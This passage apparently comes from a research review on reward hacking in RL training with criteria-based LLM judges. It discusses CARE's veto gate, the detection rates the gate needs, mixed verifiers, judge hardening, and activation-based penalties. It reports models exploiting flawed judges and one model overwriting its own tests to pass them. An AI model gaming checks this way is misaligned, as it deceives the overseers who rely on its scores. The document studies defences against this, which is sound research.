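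In addition to the checks described earlier, Fan and Yoon rewrite vague criteria during training. When they retrained a model from the start with the final criteria held fixed, it gained only 5 per cent of the full method's improvement on difficult health conversations and 21 per cent on dental X-rays. They suggest that the criteria have to change as the model's errors change, but the retrained model may also have lacked the method's other checks.

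### CARE's veto against detected exploits

*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a hard gate as a defence against exploits, although the payoffs above make such a gate look like the worst choice. The method trains models on open-ended requests, each with its own list of criteria. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the highest-scoring answer seems to have met a criterion by a trick, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the trick. Any later answer that breaks the new criterion earns zero.

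In one case, a user requested a sports broadcast script, but the criteria required only "a script", and the model returned computer code. The judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script. Without the veto, an answer that broke one criterion out of ten would lose a tenth of the reward and could make it up on other criteria. Li and colleagues say the veto makes such hacking "categorically unprofitable".

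That is true only if the veto always detects the exploit. If it detects the exploit in B with probability q, B earns (1 − q) × 0.95 on average. For B to earn less than A, q has to exceed 16 per cent. The threshold rises to 53 per cent for C and 89 per cent for the refusal. If every honest answer earns zero under a factuality gate, the exploit earns more than any of them unless detection is certain. A veto therefore works well when the model has a good honest alternative, and much less well on prompts where it has none and the exploit gains the most reward.

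Detection also takes effect late, because a new criterion applies only when its prompt appears again, about 94 steps later in these experiments. The exploit earns full reward until then. Each criterion belongs to one prompt, so the judge has to detect the same exploit separately on other prompts.

The experiments still support the veto. On InfoBench, a test of following instructions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.9 with the veto and 80.8 when the new criteria counted as ordinary terms in the average. These runs used only the part of the method that repairs exploited criteria. Without reference answers, the score fell to 77.4, below the 81.2 for training with fixed criteria. Stronger models agreed with the judge's decisions about hacking 95 per cent of the time when the judge had a reference answer and 65 per cent when it didn't. The veto therefore did well partly because the judge was good at detecting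 hacking. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the veto amplifies the harm from a badly written criterion.

None of this tested factual accuracy. For long answers, a developer could veto known tricks, such as copying the prompt, and apply a milder rule to ordinary false claims. The milder rule would limit the reward a model could get from an undetected trick on hard prompts.

### Remedies during training

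The most direct remedy is to use a trusted verifier some of the time, which Egashira and colleagues tested by alternating the flawed verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was mostly enough to make learning delayed rather than stuck at a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the feature that the flawed verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Once every answer exploited the flaw, the flawed verifier gave them all the same reward, so the model learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. For long answers, no perfect verifier exists, and having people check the claims at every second step would be very expensive.

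Training can still succeed if the flawed verifier catches an exploit only some of the time. When the programming word worked only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 per cent, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This suggests choosing at random between two verifiers with different weaknesses, so that a trick that works on only one succeeds half the time. Under the hard gate, the exploited B would then average 0.475, well below A. No experiment here tests this for factuality, and the gain would be small if both verifiers had the same weaknesses.

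Developers can also train the judge to resist known tricks. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu fine-tuned their judges on the tricks they had found, which cut the average number of wrongly accepted answers per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by such answers. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

Wu and Tang instead used the internal activity of the model being trained. They identified a pattern associated with taking shortcuts and reduced the advantage of answers that showed it strongly. On programming tasks where the model could overwrite its own tests, the share of answers in which it cheated fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent. The share of problems it solved rose only from 1.2 to 12.0 per cent, so most of the answers without cheating were still wrong.

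Some weaknesses are easier to fix before training. For the leaky programming tests, an audit of 16 sampled answers per task predicted where the errors would occur, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the errors. To audit a fact-checker in a similar way, a developer would look for features common among the false claims it accepts. The audit can find only features that the model already produces, so the developer would have to repeat it during training.

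Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, and each study covered one task or a few models. They found no method shown to work against random and exploitable errors at the same time.
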